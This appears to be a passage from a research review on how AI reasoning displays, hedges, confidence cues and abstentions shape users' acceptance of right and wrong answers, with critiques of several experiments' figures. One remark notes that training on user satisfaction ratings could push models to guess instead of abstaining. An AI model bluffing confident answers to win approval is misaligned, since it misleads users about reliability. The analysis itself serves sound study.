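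The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column gives the acceptance gap, which can be calculated from the other two columns.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
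|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this very well. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw only the answer, but accepted many more right ones. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was as wide as it was for people who saw two-sided arguments.

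The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and of right answers by 13.6 points. When half the answers are wrong, the net effect is beneficial unless $L$ is above about 3.6.

All of these comparisons are uncertain because each percentage is based on about 100 judgments and has a margin of error of about 10 points. Even the difference between a gap of 6 and a gap of 21 could be due to chance. Two-sided arguments seem the most likely to reduce acceptance of wrong answers, but the study is too small to establish that they do. In every group, people still accepted nearly half or more of the wrong answers.

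People's sense of whether an explanation had helped them was a poor guide to its value. When they said that the full reasoning had helped them understand the answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers as correct, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were right.

In those problems, users knew less than the model. The employee often knows more than the assistant, for example that she is on a temporary contract. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested such a case with 752 people, who earned money for each correct decision.

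Participants predicted which job candidates a simulated company would hire. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI had the same information, the candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw the candidate's personality fit, which influenced the outcome most, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked this information. Participants decided once alone and again after seeing the AI's recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a brief or an extensive explanation of its reasoning.

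On the second set of candidates, final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. People therefore deferred to the AI somewhat more when they saw its reasoning, even though they knew it was missing the most important fact. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference.

The extra information raised people's accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning crowds out what people know. But these gains are measured from accuracy on the first set of candidates, which they report was slightly higher with reasoning. The smaller gains may therefore partly reflect a better starting point, and so overstate how much worse the final decisions were. The 4-point rise in agreement is firmer evidence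 for their conclusion.

### Hedges, percentages and labels

Warnings about uncertainty are meant to make people more careful. They may not improve people's decisions if they also make them more wary of correct answers.

In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues compared plain answers to medical questions with answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The hedge lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. Later papers disagree on whether the hedge improved people's judgment. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, report that it reduced overreliance on incorrect answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, report that people accepted fewer answers without becoming more accurate. Overreliance can fall because people accept fewer answers overall,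 right or wrong, so a drop in overreliance alone doesn't show that they got better at spotting errors.

The experiment by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues shows that hedging can have drawbacks. Using a slider, 304 people rated how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and adjusted their rating. The response was hedged, neutral or emphatic, and contained either a little supporting detail or a lot.

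People moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one, averaged over facts and opinions. They moved away from its position in 22.7% of cases after a hedged response and in 17.6% after a neutral one. Adding detail, such as sources and statistics, made responses more persuasive. Emphatic responses were no better than hedged ones at getting people to reverse their view.

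The AI was always right on the factual claims, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. Moving away from the AI's answer on those claims was therefore a mistake. Because the AI gave no wrong factual answers, the experiment can't show whether hedges would have helped people reject them.

Warren and colleagues did include wrong answers. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with no cue or with one of several, including a label of "high" or "low" confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), and source icons with or without a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot but didn't act on the advice.

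The format used to show confidence mattered little. People gave slightly higher trust ratings with a plain confidence label than with a percentage, by 0.13 standard deviations. Perceived accuracy did not differ clearly between any two formats.

The confidence level in the cue mattered a bit more. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, almost the same difference. The cue therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. It had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so it didn't help people tell them apart.

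The confidence labels couldn't have helped much, because the researchers attached both the high and low labels to right answers and to wrong ones. If the high label had appeared only on right answers and the low label only on wrong ones, the same effects would have widened the difference in ratings from about 0.15 to 0.30 points, which is still small. When participants learned whether the answer was right, the cues stopped mattering, and trust fell further after a wrong answer labeled high confidence than after one labeled low.

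People may also misread confidence percentages. In the interviews, some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### Why the placement of a hedge matters

Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of an answer by $d$ points, whether or not the answer is right. If the system hedges a share $h_w$ of its wrong answers and a share $h_r$ of its right ones, the acceptance gap changes by

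$$d \times (h_w - h_r)$$

If a system hedges right and wrong answers equally often, the gap stays the same, however strongly people react to hedging. The gap grows only if the system hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. For example, if $d$ is 40 and the system hedges 55% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones (made-up numbers), acceptance falls by 22 points for wrong answers and 18 for right ones, so the gap grows by 4 points.

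Poelitz and colleagues tested good and bad placement with 210 people. Participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, without being able to see the board. They then judged whether the AI had chosen the intended piece and said how they would respond. With the AI's usual messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones.

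In another version, the AI described the piece precisely, and the researchers added a hedge to moves they knew were wrong. Participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones, a gap of 38 points. Some of this improvement came from the precise description rather than the hedge.

No real system can reliably identify its own wrong answers. When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, people became more cautious but did not make better decisions. Hedges can help users a good deal, but their benefit depends on how well the model can identify its doubtful answers.

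Users also need a better option than accepting an uncertain answer. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which confidence scores made people more selective but didn't improve their decisions, because people also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. The employee is better off because she can phone the personnel department, so the staff assistant should include the department's number when it expresses uncertainty.

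### How users judge a system that abstains

When an assistant abstains, users can't accept a wrong answer, but they may resent getting no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 answers to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Some people saw equal numbers of true and false answers, with no abstentions. For others, the system abstained on two or four of the 18 questions, with or without giving a reason.

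People were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with abstentions. An unexplained abstention scored about 1.2 out of 5. The published differences imply that a false answer scored about 1.6 points higher than an abstention on average, although people rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Training models on ratings like these could encourage guessing, just as accuracy-only tests do.

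When an assistant abstained only twice, giving a short reason, such as not having found enough relevant information, raised users' satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Explanations may therefore stop helping if a company sets a strict threshold for answering, because its assistant will abstain more often.

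Overall ratings of the system didn't differ significantly between the versions, except among people who strongly dislike uncertainty. They rated the version that always answered higher, by about 0.4 points on a 5-point scale. Users can evidently dislike an abstention without thinking less of the assistant.

People also didn't treat abstention as a sign that the system's other answers were more reliable. Nahar and colleagues suggest that users don't automatically recognise caution as good judgment. But half of the remaining answers were false in every version, so the abstaining system was no more reliable when it answered. People might trust a system more if it abstained on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

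In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) measured what people did after an adviser had sometimes abstained. The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance. For each one, they chose on their own first and could then change their minds. One group received advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two.

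Among the 115 people who rated themselves highest on financial skill, acceptance of the final advice was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% after abstentions. Among the others, it was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% after abstentions, a difference that could be chance. Averaged over everyone, the effect was close to zero. Abstention seems to suit confident users better than others, which a company would miss if it measured only the average.

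For the self-rated experts, abstention mainly prevented a decline. On decisions where their first choice was poor, their acceptance of advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% when the AI kept advising them, but stayed at or above 60% in the group whose AI abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice. But they estimate that lower effort raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference needs another explanation.

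The advice in this experiment was always sound, and the AI abstained at random. Accepting more advice could therefore only help, and the results don't show whether people would be better at rejecting bad advice from a system that sometimes abstains.

There is very little direct evidence on whether users leave a system that abstains for one that always answers. None of these experiments gave people that choice. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), which interviewed users of an AI research assistant for policy and development work, one user found its "I don't know" replies very useful, while another said they would go to Google if such replies kept appearing. This shows that some users might leave, but not how many. To measure that, researchers would have to let people choose between two assistants over several weeks and record which one they kept using.

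Access to an assistant that always answers may also make users less willing to admit what they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people difficult questions and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong.

With AI advice available, people almost stopped declining to answer. They gave correct answers about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. This happened whether they asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people follow the advice less and decline more often, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.
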